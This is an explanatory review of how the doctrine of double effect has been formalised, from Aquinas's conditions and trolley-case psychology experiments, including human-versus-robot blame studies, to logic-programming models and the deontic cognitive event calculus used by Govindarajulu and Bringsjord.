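# Formalising the doctrine of double effect in the deontic cognitive event calculus

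## The doctrine of double effect and the cases that test it

The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle about actions that have both a good effect and a gravely harmful one. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm, such as a death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Philosophers and theologians have applied it to civilian deaths in war, pain relief for the dying, abortion and self-defence. In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote the doctrine as conditions in a formal logic and used a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) to check those conditions on two imaginary cases. They drew heavily on the traditional conditions and standard runaway-trolley cases from older ethics, and on psychology experiments about how people judge those cases.

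### Aquinas and the four conditions

Historians usually trace the doctrine to Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, which asks whether one may lawfully kill a man in self-defence. Aquinas began with the case against it, citing Augustine, who had allowed soldiers and public officials to kill on behalf of others but had not allowed a private person to kill to save himself. Aquinas replied that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects", of which the agent intends only one (in the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*). The defender intends to save his own life, and killing his attacker is "beside the intention", so the act is not unlawful. But a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, because his act is out of proportion to its end.

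Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains the importance of intention by pointing to Aquinas's wider theory. Aquinas held that what an agent intends determines the moral kind of the act, and that some kinds of act are wrong in all circumstances. On this view, one cannot say which act the agent performed without knowing the intention.

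Later Catholic writers turned the passage into a list of conditions. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 requires all of the following, here in paraphrase:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

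The second and third conditions overlap, since anyone who knowingly uses a harm as a means also intends it, but an act can meet the third and fail the second. Someone might divert a trolley both to save five people and because he hates the man on the other track. The man's death contributes nothing to the rescue, so the third condition holds, but the agent intends the death, so the second fails. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* makes clear that the third condition concerns the order of causes, not necessarily the order in time, so a harm can come before the good and still be a side effect. That version also includes a requirement missing from Mangan's list, that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, went further and argued that agents must accept extra risk to themselves, or give up some of the benefit,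 to reduce the harm.

Moschella thinks it is a mistake to treat the fourth condition, as readers often do, as a sum in which the good must outweigh the bad, and that trolley cases encourage this mistake because they set five strangers against one and leave only numbers to compare. If the one is your eight-year-old daughter and the five are escaped murderers, you can no longer judge whether the reason is proportionate by counting people. This makes the condition harder to program than it looks, since a program needs some way to compare effects and the obvious way is to use numbers.

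The doctrine does not permit all unintended harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he foresees the death without intending it. Versions of the doctrine also differ in how strictly they forbid intended harm. The traditional Catholic version absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means, whereas a weaker, secular version requires only that harm as a means have a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

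### Ends, means and side effects

An intended end is what an agent acts to bring about. An intended means is something the agent chooses because he expects it to help bring about that end. A foreseen side effect is a result he expects from his action but that is not part of his plan. The standard example compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, so the loss of resolve is the end and the deaths are the means. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die as a side effect. Both may be equally certain of the deaths, and they may kill the same number of people. Under the doctrine, terror bombing is impermissible, while tactical bombing is permissible if it meets the other conditions.

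Certainty, then, does not turn a foreseen harm into an intended one. A better guide is whether the agent would have failed if the harm had not occurred. On Moschella's account, to choose something is to set one's will on it, so an agent who does not achieve it has failed. If every civilian had left the city the night before, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, but the tactical bomber's would have been unaffected. Strictly, though, the terror bomber needs the enemy only to believe that the civilians are dead, which makes it harder to show that he intends their deaths. Philosophers call this difficulty in separating intended from foreseen harm the problem of closeness. Other critics, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that an agent's intention can by itself settle whether an act is permissible.

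### The switch, the footbridge and the loop

Trolley cases reduce such examples to a few features that an author can vary one at a time. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where one person is standing. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley.

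The doctrine appears to distinguish clearly between the switch and footbridge cases. In the switch case, turning the trolley saves the five, who would have been just as safe had the side track been empty. The death of the one is therefore a side effect, and the second and third conditions hold. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, so both conditions fail. The 2014 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists among the doctrine's standard applications that it would be wrong to throw someone into the trolley's path but permissible to divert the trolley. The current edition is more careful about the switch, since showing that the death is a side effect does not by itself justify turning the trolley. The fourth condition must also hold.

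In the loop case, the bystander again turns a switch, but the side track bends round and rejoins the main track ahead of the five people. If the side track were empty, the trolley would still kill them. They live only because it hits the one person, whose body stops it. The bystander makes the same bodily movement as in the switch case, but the causal structure is that of the footbridge case, so the doctrine as usually read forbids turning the switch. Many people find that hard to accept. One response is Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, on which an agent may rely on a harm that the good causally requires without intending that harm.

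### How people judge the cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested whether ordinary people draw these distinctions in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. Between September 2003 and January 2004, they put four trolley stories to visitors to a Harvard website. About 5,000 people from 120 countries responded, with English speakers heavily overrepresented. Each participant read three dilemmas and a control story, and answered a question such as "Is it morally permissible for Denise to switch the train to the side track?" The researchers compared only answers to the first story each person saw, so that earlier stories could not influence the results. They also excluded the 2.7% who failed a control by permitting a death that the agent could have avoided without sacrificing anything.

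Denise faces the switch case and Frank the footbridge case. Ned faces a loop case, in which his switch turns the train onto a side track only temporarily, and a man on that track is the "heavy object" that will slow the train and give five men time to escape. Oscar's case uses the same track, but the heavy object is inanimate and a man happens to be standing in front of it. The table lists the results of Hauser and colleagues beside the doctrine's verdicts.

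| Case | Role of the one person's death | Verdict under the doctrine | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise (switch) | Side effect | Permissible, if proportionate | 89% |
| Frank (footbridge) | Means | Impermissible | 11% |
| Ned (loop) | Means | Impermissible | 56% |
| Oscar (loop, with a separate weight) | Side effect | Permissible, if proportionate | 72% |

The famous result in the first two rows fits the doctrine and other explanations equally well. Frank touches his victim and Denise does not, and Frank exposes a man to a new threat while Denise redirects an existing one. The cases of Ned and Oscar were designed to remove those differences. Both men throw a switch to redirect the same train, and neither touches anybody, so the gap between them is much better evidence that people distinguish means from side effects. That gap is statistically significant but only 16 percentage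 points, compared with 78 for the first pair, so the doctrine seems to account for a modest part of people's aversion to the footbridge case.

The third row shows a further problem, which is that 56% of respondents permitted what Ned did although the doctrine forbids it. The pattern that fits the doctrine is a difference between two groups of respondents, and it is not evidence that most individuals follow the doctrine. Only 5.8% of people who saw both stories in one session judged them differently, probably because the wording was nearly identical. The researchers therefore wrote again, on average 20 weeks later, to people who had seen only one story and whose answer had agreed with the doctrine. Of the 207 who replied, only a third gave both verdicts that the doctrine requires, judging Oscar's act permissible and Ned's impermissible.

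Few of the participants who distinguished the cases could explain why. The standard for an adequate explanation was generous, since participants only had to give some real factual difference between the two stories as their reason. For the switch and the footbridge, the researchers coded 597 explanations and set aside 267 that were blank or added assumptions. Of the rest, 30% were adequate, with 41% among people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among people who had not. For Ned and Oscar, only three of the 23 usable explanations were adequate, a low proportion but from a very small sample.

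Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used a smaller sample but a more systematic design. Their 332 participants, also volunteers on the web, rated each agent's conduct from 1 ("Forbidden") through 4 ("Permissible") to 7 ("Obligatory"). The results are therefore differences in average rating, not percentages like those of 2007. The stories formed 18 pairs, and the stories in each pair differed in one respect: action or omission, intended or merely foreseen harm, contact or no contact. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that he will slow a boxcar (a railway wagon). In another, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. In a third, Frank pushes the man with his hands.

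Participants rated intended harm as worse than foreseen harm in all six of the pairs that tested it, by between 0.24 and 1.12 points. They rated Evan half a point worse than Dennis, but they rated Frank 1.07 points worse than Evan, although Evan and Frank both use the man as a means and differ only in whether they touch him. The effects of intention and physical contact each average just under half a point over their six pairs. Physical contact therefore rivals double effect as an explanation of the footbridge verdict, and it had the larger influence in the boxcar stories.

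The principles differ more sharply in participants' explanations than in their ratings. When asked why they had judged an action worse than an omission, 81% gave a reason that could account for their answers, compared with 60% for contact and 32% for intention. In 22% of the explanations for the intention pairs, participants said they did not know how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the two cases. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people mostly use the intention principle without being able to put it into words.

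Cushman and Young (2011) found that the contrast between means and side effect also changes how people represent events unrelated to morality, and offered evidence that the contrast influences moral judgment through these non-moral representations. If so, people whose verdicts resemble the doctrine's may be applying a general understanding of action rather than moral knowledge. Joshua Knobe's experiments raise a different worry, because participants were more inclined to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. People might first decide that pushing the man is wrong and then describe his death as part of the plan. This possibility matters for formalising the doctrine, because the formal conditions need a fact about intention as an input, and that fact has to be available before the moral verdict.

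### When the agent is a robot

All these stories have a human agent. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, in which the agent was either a person or a robot. In a coal mine, a repairman or an advanced repair robot sees a train with four miners aboard and no working brakes, and can direct it onto a side rail where it will kill a single miner. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

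Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that, in the second experiment, 49% of participants called the human's decision morally wrong when he diverted the train and 15% did when he left it alone. The pattern reversed for the robot, with 13% calling its decision wrong when it diverted the train and 30% when it did not. Participants still blamed the robot somewhat more for acting than for not acting, with ratings of 40 and 29 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 60 and 12 for the human.

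None of the four conditions refers to the kind of agent. If people really hold robots to a different standard, a robot that complies with double effect might still fail to meet it. But Scheutz and Malle suggest another explanation for their earlier results. The coal-mine story was ambiguous, and participants may have taken the miner's death as a means when a human acted and as a side effect when a robot did. For a follow-up with 199 new participants, they rewrote the story so that the train slows down because it hits the miner. Participants' first judgments then no longer differed between human and robot. Whichever agent they read about, 36% called the diversion wrong and 16% called inaction wrong.

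That result is suggestive, but the new story also added wording about how the four miners "can be saved", which could have had its own effect. Making the death plainly a means also raised the share who condemned the act only from about 30% to 36%, which is odd given the doctrine. Other studies have also found the difference between agents. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found in three more studies that people blame robots more for inaction than for action and humans more for action than for inaction, a stronger reversal than in the 2015 blame scores. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel patterns of greater blame for robots that fail to intervene among participants in the United States and Japan.

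### Description and justification

If a formal version of the doctrine matched the common verdict in every trolley case, that would be evidence that the doctrine describes, at least roughly, how people judge. It would not show that the doctrine is true, because those judgments could be mistaken. To conclude that the doctrine is true, we would also have to assume that our intuitions about such cases are a reliable guide to right and wrong.

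The findings about contact make that premise difficult to use. In the same 332 people, using the same method, Cushman and colleagues found that we judge a killing worse when the killer touches the victim. If agreement with common judgment were enough to establish a moral principle, it would also establish that contact makes killing worse, which hardly anybody believes. Several participants rejected this principle as soon as they noticed that it had guided them. A defender of double effect may reply that only the intuitions we still endorse after reflection count. That is reasonable, but these data give double effect little support on that basis, because participants denied that the difference mattered slightly more often for intention (17%) than for contact (13%).

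Defenders give the intuitions some weight. For Moschella, the doctrine's lasting appeal, despite many supposed refutations, may be a reason to reconsider the natural-law theory behind it. She also argues, independently, that choosing something forms our character in a way that merely accepting it does not. The consequentialist Joshua Greene regards the widespread reluctance to push the man as irrational. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose earlier papers did much to make the trolley cases famous, came to think in 2008 that a bystander ought not to turn the trolley at all. Elizabeth Anscombe upheld the absolute form of double effect but denied that it permits anyone to turn the trolley, so on her reading the 89% approval of Denise's choice is no evidence for the doctrine.

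## The first logical and programmed versions, 2007 to 2016

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, named four earlier projects that had modelled the doctrine with some rigour. Two had produced programs that decided trolley cases. Representing an action and a death in a program is fairly easy, but it is hard to find a rule that separates a death used as a means from one that is only a side effect. Each project did this in its own way.

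### Labelling a killing as intentional

The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya published the earliest of these programs in 2007 and later expanded the work. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* uses logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and if-then rules, and running it derives what follows from them. Each decision open to the agent is a hypothesis that the program can adopt to derive its consequences. In the footbridge case, the agent can either watch or shove the man. If the program adopts the hypothesis of shoving, it derives that the man is on the track, that the trolley stops because he is heavy, that one person dies and that the five survive.

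The harm in these programs is a number of deaths, with a label recording whether the killing was intentional. Two rules assign the label, given here in plainer words than the original code:

```
five saved, N killed intentionally    <-  X is human, X stops the train, N people die
five saved, N killed unintentionally  <-  X is an object, X stops the train, N people die
```

The program then applies the doctrine in two stages. First, a constraint rules out every decision that leads to an intentional killing, which corresponds to the condition about means. Second, a preference rule selects the remaining decision that would lead to fewer deaths, which corresponds to proportionality. If the numbers of deaths are equal, the program lets the trolley continue.

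Pereira and Saptawijaya ran six cases. The program permits turning the trolley in the switch case, and it forbids shoving the man off the footbridge or turning the trolley onto the loop. It permits Oscar's choice, where a separate weight slows the trolley. In the other two cases, the agent throws a switch connected to a footbridge. Victor's switch drops a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley, and the program forbids this. Walter's switch brings down the footbridge itself, which stops the trolley and kills a man standing on the bridge, and the program permits this. When they put a rock beside the man on the footbridge, the program selected shoving the rock.

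Pereira and Saptawijaya report that these verdicts agree with those of most people. That is doubtful for the loop case, since most of Hauser and colleagues' respondents judged Ned's action permissible.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that such programs have the moral answer built in, because the programmer writes down which outcomes count as intentional killings. The program therefore does no reasoning about intention, and each new story needs a new program. I think this is only partly fair. Nearly the same two rules assign the label in five of the six cases, and "a human being stops the train" is a crude test of whether someone's body is the means. But in the switch case a single rule declares the killing unintentional. The test also works only in stories about trains, so a programmer would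 have to write another rule to add the terror bomber.

### Removing the harm to see whether the goal fails

Pereira and Saptawijaya later replaced the label with a general test in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*. Given the harm E and the agent's goal G, they evaluate the sentence "If E had not happened, G would not have happened." If the sentence is true, E is a means to G and the action is impermissible; otherwise, E is a side effect. They evaluate the sentence in three steps adapted from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, but without his probabilities.

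The footbridge is not among that paper's examples, so the program below is an adaptation of its loop program and not the authors' own:

```
five_saved      <-  man_hit
man_hit         <-  man_on_track, trolley_coming
man_on_track    <-  push
trolley_coming
```

1. Explain what happened. The trolley hit the man and the five survived. A push is the only available hypothesis that explains both facts, so we add it to the program.
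2. Intervene on the harm. We change the rule for `man_hit` so that an intervention can block it, and then impose that intervention. The push still happens and the man is still on the track, but the program can no longer conclude that the trolley hits him.
3. Predict the result. The only rule for `five_saved` requires `man_hit`, so the five are not saved.

In the footbridge case, the sentence "If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved" is true, so the push is impermissible. In the switch case, the five survive because the trolley has left the main track, and the rule for their survival does not mention the man. They would still survive if the collision were blocked, so the collision is a side effect. The paper's examples of the terror bomber and the tactical bomber work in the same way. Pereira and Saptawijaya's shorter 2015 account, *Conterfactual in Critical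 Morality*, simply deletes the rule that would normally produce the harm.

This improves on the labels, because the program now works out from the causal rules whether the harm is a means. But the answer depends on how the programmer describes the harm. Suppose we add a rule that the man dies if the trolley hits him, and treat his death as the harm instead of the collision. Blocking the death does not prevent the collision, so the trolley still stops and the five survive. His death would then count as a side effect, and the test would permit the push. This is the problem of closeness again, and the test has no rule for choosing between the descriptions. It also has no proportionality condition, so on its own it would permit an agent to kill a thousand people as a side effect of saving one.

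In Pereira and Saptawijaya's program for the loop case, the man is on the side track from the start, and the five survive only if the trolley hits him. Blocking the collision would kill the five, so double effect forbids turning the trolley. They then add another test for Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which forbids acting in order to bring about a harm but may permit acting because the harm will occur. The program checks the claim that, without a push, the trolley would have missed the man. In the loop case nobody pushed him, so the program finds no explanation involving a push, the claim is false, and triple effect permits turning the trolley. In a variant, the side track starts empty and the agent pushes a man onto it, so the claim is true and both doctrines forbid the act. Their earlier program for triple effect gave the same verdicts by counting a killing as intentional only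 if the agent had put the man on the track.

These are the verdicts Kamm's doctrine is supposed to give, but the test depends only on what the agent did, not on why he did it. A bystander who turned the trolley in order to hit a man already there would pass the test, although the doctrine of triple effect forbids this.

### Acts as trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail treated double effect as part of a psychological theory. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) describes his project as an account of moral and legal intuitions along the lines of Noam Chomsky's account of language. On this view, people judge acts by unconscious rules, much as they recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the grammar. To apply these rules, they must first turn a story into a structured description of what the agent did, which Mikhail's 2011 analysis represents as a tree.

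The trunk is a chain of descriptions of the agent's conduct that leads up to his goal. On the footbridge, he pushes the man, puts him in the trolley's path, makes the trolley hit him, stops the trolley, and saves the five, doing each by doing the one before. Everything on the trunk below the goal is a means. Anything the agent knowingly causes that does not lead to the goal is a side effect and goes on a branch. In the switch case, the trunk runs from throwing the switch to turning the trolley to saving the five, and the collision with the man is on a branch.

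Mikhail describes the harms in legal terms such as battery (roughly, harmful contact without consent). The battery is a means in the footbridge case and a side effect in the switch case. Describing the harm this way reduces the problem of closeness, because in the footbridge case the contact itself stops the trolley, whether or not the man dies.

Trolley stories rarely include the agent's intentions, so the analysis also needs a way to supply them. Mikhail's rules establish the order of events, then what caused what, then which effects are good or bad, and finally what the agent intends. The default assumption is that the agent is aiming at the good effects and not at the bad ones. The effects are therefore evaluated before the intentions are identified. This need not be circular, though it might look so after Joshua Knobe's experiments, because one can recognise that a death is bad without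 having decided that the act which caused it was wrong.

### Causing and preventing

Berreby and colleagues wanted to describe the world without moral labels and then apply ethical rules to that description. They used the event calculus, a logical theory of how events start and stop states of the world, called fluents. They wrote it in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions that are consistent with all the rules. The agent acts at time 0, and later events happen automatically once their preconditions hold. In their version of the trolley problem, the train starts on section 0 of the main track, with five people on section 4, one person on section 3 of a side track and an onlooker on a bridge. The agent can either throw the switch or push the onlooker. They define a harm as an event that violates someone's right, such as a crash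 that ends a person's state of being alive.

The authors define causing and preventing separately. An event causes a state by bringing it about, and a state helps cause an event if it is a precondition of that event and the event then happens. These links form chains. One event prevents another if it meets three requirements:

- it removes a precondition of the other event, either directly or further back in the chain;
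- all the other preconditions hold;
- the other event never happens.

An action is impermissible if it causes a harm that prevents another harm. Three more rules cover the other combinations, such as when the harm causes something good.

If the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2, the train crashes into him at time 2 and stops. The program lists this crash as preventing the crash into the five, so it classifies the push as impermissible. If the agent throws the switch, the switch prevents the crash into the five. The train hits the person on the side track at time 4, but that crash prevents nothing, so the program permits the switch. The printed output for the switch case also shows the train moving along the main track at time 0, which puts it on both tracks at time 1. It goes no further along the main track only because the program allows one automatic event at a time. The verdict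 is still the intended one, but the mistake shows how easy it is to get timing wrong even in a very simple story.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's later test relies on counterfactuals, whereas Berreby and colleagues reject them as a definition of cause. In their example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands by with another rock. If Suzy had not thrown hers, Billy would have thrown his and broken the bottle anyway. A counterfactual definition would therefore not count Suzy's throw as the cause, although it clearly was.

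The same difficulty can change a moral verdict. Suppose a boulder is about to roll onto the track behind the man pushed from the footbridge, and would stop the trolley if his body did not. The five would have survived without the collision, so under the counterfactual test the collision is a side effect and the push is permitted. The rules of Berreby and colleagues are based on the actual events, in which the man's body stops the trolley, so they still forbid the push.

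Pereira and Saptawijaya consider a related case in which two allied countries bomb civilians and either country's killings would be enough to terrorise the enemy. Removing only one country's killings would still leave the enemy terrorised, so Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the alliance as a single agent and remove both. This gives the right answer, but only because the programmer knows which causes to remove together.

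Berreby and colleagues still use some counterfactual reasoning. Saying that the switch prevented a crash means that the crash would otherwise have happened, which is why they include the requirement about the other preconditions. They check this requirement by following possible links between events and states, without simulating the scenario a second time.

A larger limitation is that they combine the conditions on means and intention into one. They hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, unless a model represents intentions explicitly. This works for the two standard cases but fails for the man who turns the trolley partly because he hates the person on the side track. He intends a death that is not a means to anything else, so their program would permit his action.

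They also treat equal numbers differently from Pereira and Saptawijaya. They require only that the good effect be at least equivalent to the bad one, so killing one person as a side effect of saving one other would meet their condition, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's program would do nothing in the same case.

### Intentions as sets of consequences

Martin Mose Bentzen's *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016) combined a logic of agency with Pearl's causal graphs and kept intention separate from causation. The agents' actions are at the root of the graph and determine all the consequences. An intention is a set of consequences. In the switch case, this set would normally contain only the rescue, but for the man who hates the person on the side track, it would also contain the death. The model can therefore represent a difference between two agents whose actions and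 results are the same.

Bentzen's version is model-theoretic, meaning its conditions are true or false in a mathematical model of the situation. His full paper, *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), counts an action as permissible exactly when a certain formula is true. It applies this method to a robot dilemma that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) give a similar model for the later HERA software. Their model assigns a set of intentions to each action and a whole-number utility to each action and consequence.

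Bentzen thought that double effect might be suitable for robots in war, or in disasters where many lives are at stake. For most civilian uses, he preferred the principle that a robot should improve the situation for most of the people involved without making it worse for anyone. A robot that followed this principle could not turn the trolley.

The table compares the ways in which these projects represent the main parts of the doctrine.

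| Project | Action | Harm | What makes the harm a means | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya, labels | Hypothesis the program can adopt | Number of deaths | A human being stops the train | Label assigned by a rule |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya, counterfactuals | Hypothesis the program can adopt | A chosen event, such as a collision | The goal fails without it | Not represented separately |
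| Mikhail | Chain of descriptions | Battery or killing | It lies on the trunk leading to the goal | Inferred by default |
| Berreby and colleagues | Event at time 0 | Event that violates a right | It causes a good event or prevents a bad one | Treated as the same as using a means |
| Bentzen | Root of a causal graph | Consequence with a negative value | It has a causal influence on the good consequence | Set of consequences |

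### The complaints of 2017

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call Mikhail's treatment one of the first careful ones, but say it is not formal enough to automate. That is true, though Mikhail mainly aimed to explain human judgment. They call Bentzen's version an important first step, but complain that it had no implementation. The HERA software soon provided one.

They accept that both sets of logic programs can run, but object that the programs are extensional, meaning that replacing one name with another for the same thing does not change whether a statement is true. This does not hold for statements about belief or intention. A bystander might intend the trolley to hit the man on the track without intending it to hit his own brother, because he does not know that they are the same man. A program that treats "intends" as an ordinary relation can wrongly infer the second intention from the first.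 An appendix to the 2017 paper derives a contradiction from a similar treatment of knowledge.

They also argue that double effect requires quantification over utilities, and that programs which treat whole statements as indivisible units are not expressive enough. Most of the counterfactual examples can reasonably be described as treating statements this way. The description fits the other programs less well, because they have variables for people and tracks and compare numbers of deaths.

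The complaint about belief and intention does not change the verdict in the standard trolley cases. A single agent knows all the relevant facts and wants to save the five, and nobody has a second name. The programs have no predicate for knowledge or belief, so the contradiction cannot arise in them. Even in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own tests of the switch and the footbridge, both actions meet the conditions on prohibition, utility and intention. They differ only in whether the harm is a means, a causal question that the earlier programs could already answer.

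The conclusion of the 2017 paper nevertheless claims "the first computational simulations of the doctrine". It is not entirely clear whether this means double or triple effect, because the sentence mentions both, but Pereira and Saptawijaya had already run programs for each.

The complaint is more serious when two agents cause the same things but have different thoughts. Neither set of logic programs can be used to condemn the man who turns the trolley out of hatred. Even in this case, a program may not need a full logic of intention, since Bentzen's sets of intended consequences are enough to distinguish this man from an ordinary bystander.

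Sets of consequences are much less useful when the story depends on what people believe. For the terror bomber, a programmer could add the statement "the enemy believes that the civilians are dead", but would have to write by hand each logical connection between it and the statement that they are dead, or between it and the enemy's other beliefs. A logic with operators for belief and intention can provide general rules for such inferences.

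A bystander who wrongly thinks the side track is empty raises similar difficulties. Pereira and Saptawijaya evaluate their counterfactuals from the perspective of the person acting, so they could write his mistaken belief into the program in place of the fact. But to derive that he killed someone without foreseeing it, the program would have to represent both what he believed and what was actually on the track.

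## The deontic cognitive event calculus and its theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used an existing logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, rather than designing one specially for double effect. Bringsjord and several colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had been developing it for about ten years. "Deontic" means concerning obligation, and "cognitive" refers to states of mind such as belief. The calculus adds both to the event calculus, the logic of events and changing states that Berreby and colleagues also used.

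### Hospital robots, false beliefs and weakness of will

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) began this work with a safety proposal in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They argued that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen and written in logic. They preferred proof to testing because a robot can behave well in every trial and still go wrong in a new situation. If the code does not settle a question, the robot stops and people decide.

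Their example is a hospital with two robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay a patient's expensive pain medication to save money. For each of four ethical codes, they asked whether one can prove that neither robot takes either action. Only the code that forbids both actions yields a proof, and the proof also assumes that the robots always meet their strict obligations. The later calculus has a rule that serves a similar purpose by connecting what an agent ought to do with what it intends.

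The 2006 paper also called for proofs that human overseers could read. It therefore chose natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption, works out what follows and then discharges the assumption, much as mathematicians do. It rejected resolution, which is common in automated provers, because few people can follow the resulting proofs.

In *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008) combined the event calculus with a logic of knowledge and belief to analyse the false-belief task, a test that psychologists give to young children. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Arkoudas and Bringsjord also built an interactive theorem prover for the combined system. They wanted to get proofs from a computer,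 and set aside theorems about the logic itself.

By 2014, the calculus also had operators for desire, intention and obligation, and Bringsjord's group used it to define weakness of will, or akrasia. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce the definition in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. A weak-willed agent believes that it ought to do one thing but desires to do another, which it knows would rule out the first. The desire overrides the belief, and the agent acts on the desire. Later, the agent believes that it should have done the first thing.

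In the 2014 version, agents can intend only actions. The 2017 version lets them intend that any statement be true, such as "the man is dead at time 5". Double effect needs this because the harm is an effect of the action, and the calculus must be able to express whether the agent intended that effect.

### States, events and time

Every term in the calculus has a sort, or type. The sorts include agents, moments, events and fluents, and they prevent meaningless statements, such as one about what a moment believes. An action type, such as pushing someone, becomes an action when a particular agent performs it, and actions count as events.

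Four symbols from the event calculus do most of the work:

- `happens(e, t)`: event *e* occurs at time *t*.
- `initiates(e, f, t)`: if *e* occurs at *t*, it makes fluent *f* start to hold.
- `terminates(e, f, t)`: if *e* occurs at *t*, it makes *f* stop holding.
- `Holds(f, t)`: *f* holds at *t*.

Suppose a trolley is on the main track at time 3, when a bystander throws the switch. If `turn` stands for his action, the description is:

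```
Holds(onrails(trolley, main), 3)
happens(turn, 3)
initiates(turn, onrails(trolley, side), 3)
terminates(turn, onrails(trolley, main), 3)
```

It follows that at time 4 the trolley is on the side track and no longer on the main one. It will still be on the side track at time 10 unless an event in between ends that state. The calculus uses another symbol, `clipped`, to express that such an event occurs.

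To conclude that nothing clipped the state, we must assume that the description lists every event. If we then learn that somebody threw the switch back at time 6, we must withdraw the conclusion about time 10. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some").

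### Why knowledge cannot be an ordinary predicate

One might represent belief by adding another fluent, such as `believes(bystander, f)`. Bringsjord's research group, the RAIR Lab, rejects this in *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus*, because the event calculus is extensional, like the earlier logic programs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a proof about a murder. A detective, *a*, knows that whoever owns the knife is the killer, but has not found out that the owner is Moe. If we treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate, K, we get:

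```
1   K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))     given
2   not K(a, Killer(Moe))          given
3   Moe = owner(knife)             given
4   K(a, Killer(Moe))              from 1 and 3
5   contradiction                  from 2 and 4
```

The three premises can all be true together, so the mistake must be in line 4, which swaps "the owner of the knife" for "Moe". An extensional logic always allows that swap, even though the detective doesn't know that the two terms refer to the same man.

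The calculus avoids the contradiction by making K a modal operator, a symbol that applies to a whole statement and prevents outside facts from being used to replace one name inside it with another. The detective can still draw the conclusion once he learns that Moe owns the knife, by combining two things he knows. States such as knowing and intending need operators of this kind, which logicians call intensional, with an *s*.

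The example rules out only the simplest way of expressing knowledge in first-order logic. The authors report that several more elaborate ways also fail, but they accept that one can write the rules of a modal logic accurately in first-order logic. Their complaint about that method is that it can be extremely slow.

### The operators

Each operator for a state of mind applies to an agent, a time and a statement. In the table, φ and χ stand for statements.

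| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | At time *t*, agent *a* knows that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | At time *t*, *a* believes that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | At time *t*, *a* desires that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | At time *t*, *a* intends that φ |
| P(a, t, φ) | At time *t*, *a* perceives that φ |
| C(t, φ) | At time *t*, it is common knowledge that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | At time *t*, *a* tells *b* that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At time *t*, *a* ought to make χ true if φ holds |

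Operators can be nested, so we can write that Jack believes that Jill intends something. The operators' times matter for double effect because its conditions concern what the agent intends when he acts.

We can now represent the bystander who wrongly thinks that the side track is empty:

```
Holds(position(man, side, 3), 1)
B(bystander, 1, not Holds(position(man, side, 3), 1))
```

These statements are consistent, because beliefs can be false. We can use the first, along with facts about trolleys, to derive that turning the trolley kills the man, and the second to derive what the bystander expects to happen. Proving that he did not foresee the death is harder, because none of the rules establishes that an agent lacks a belief.

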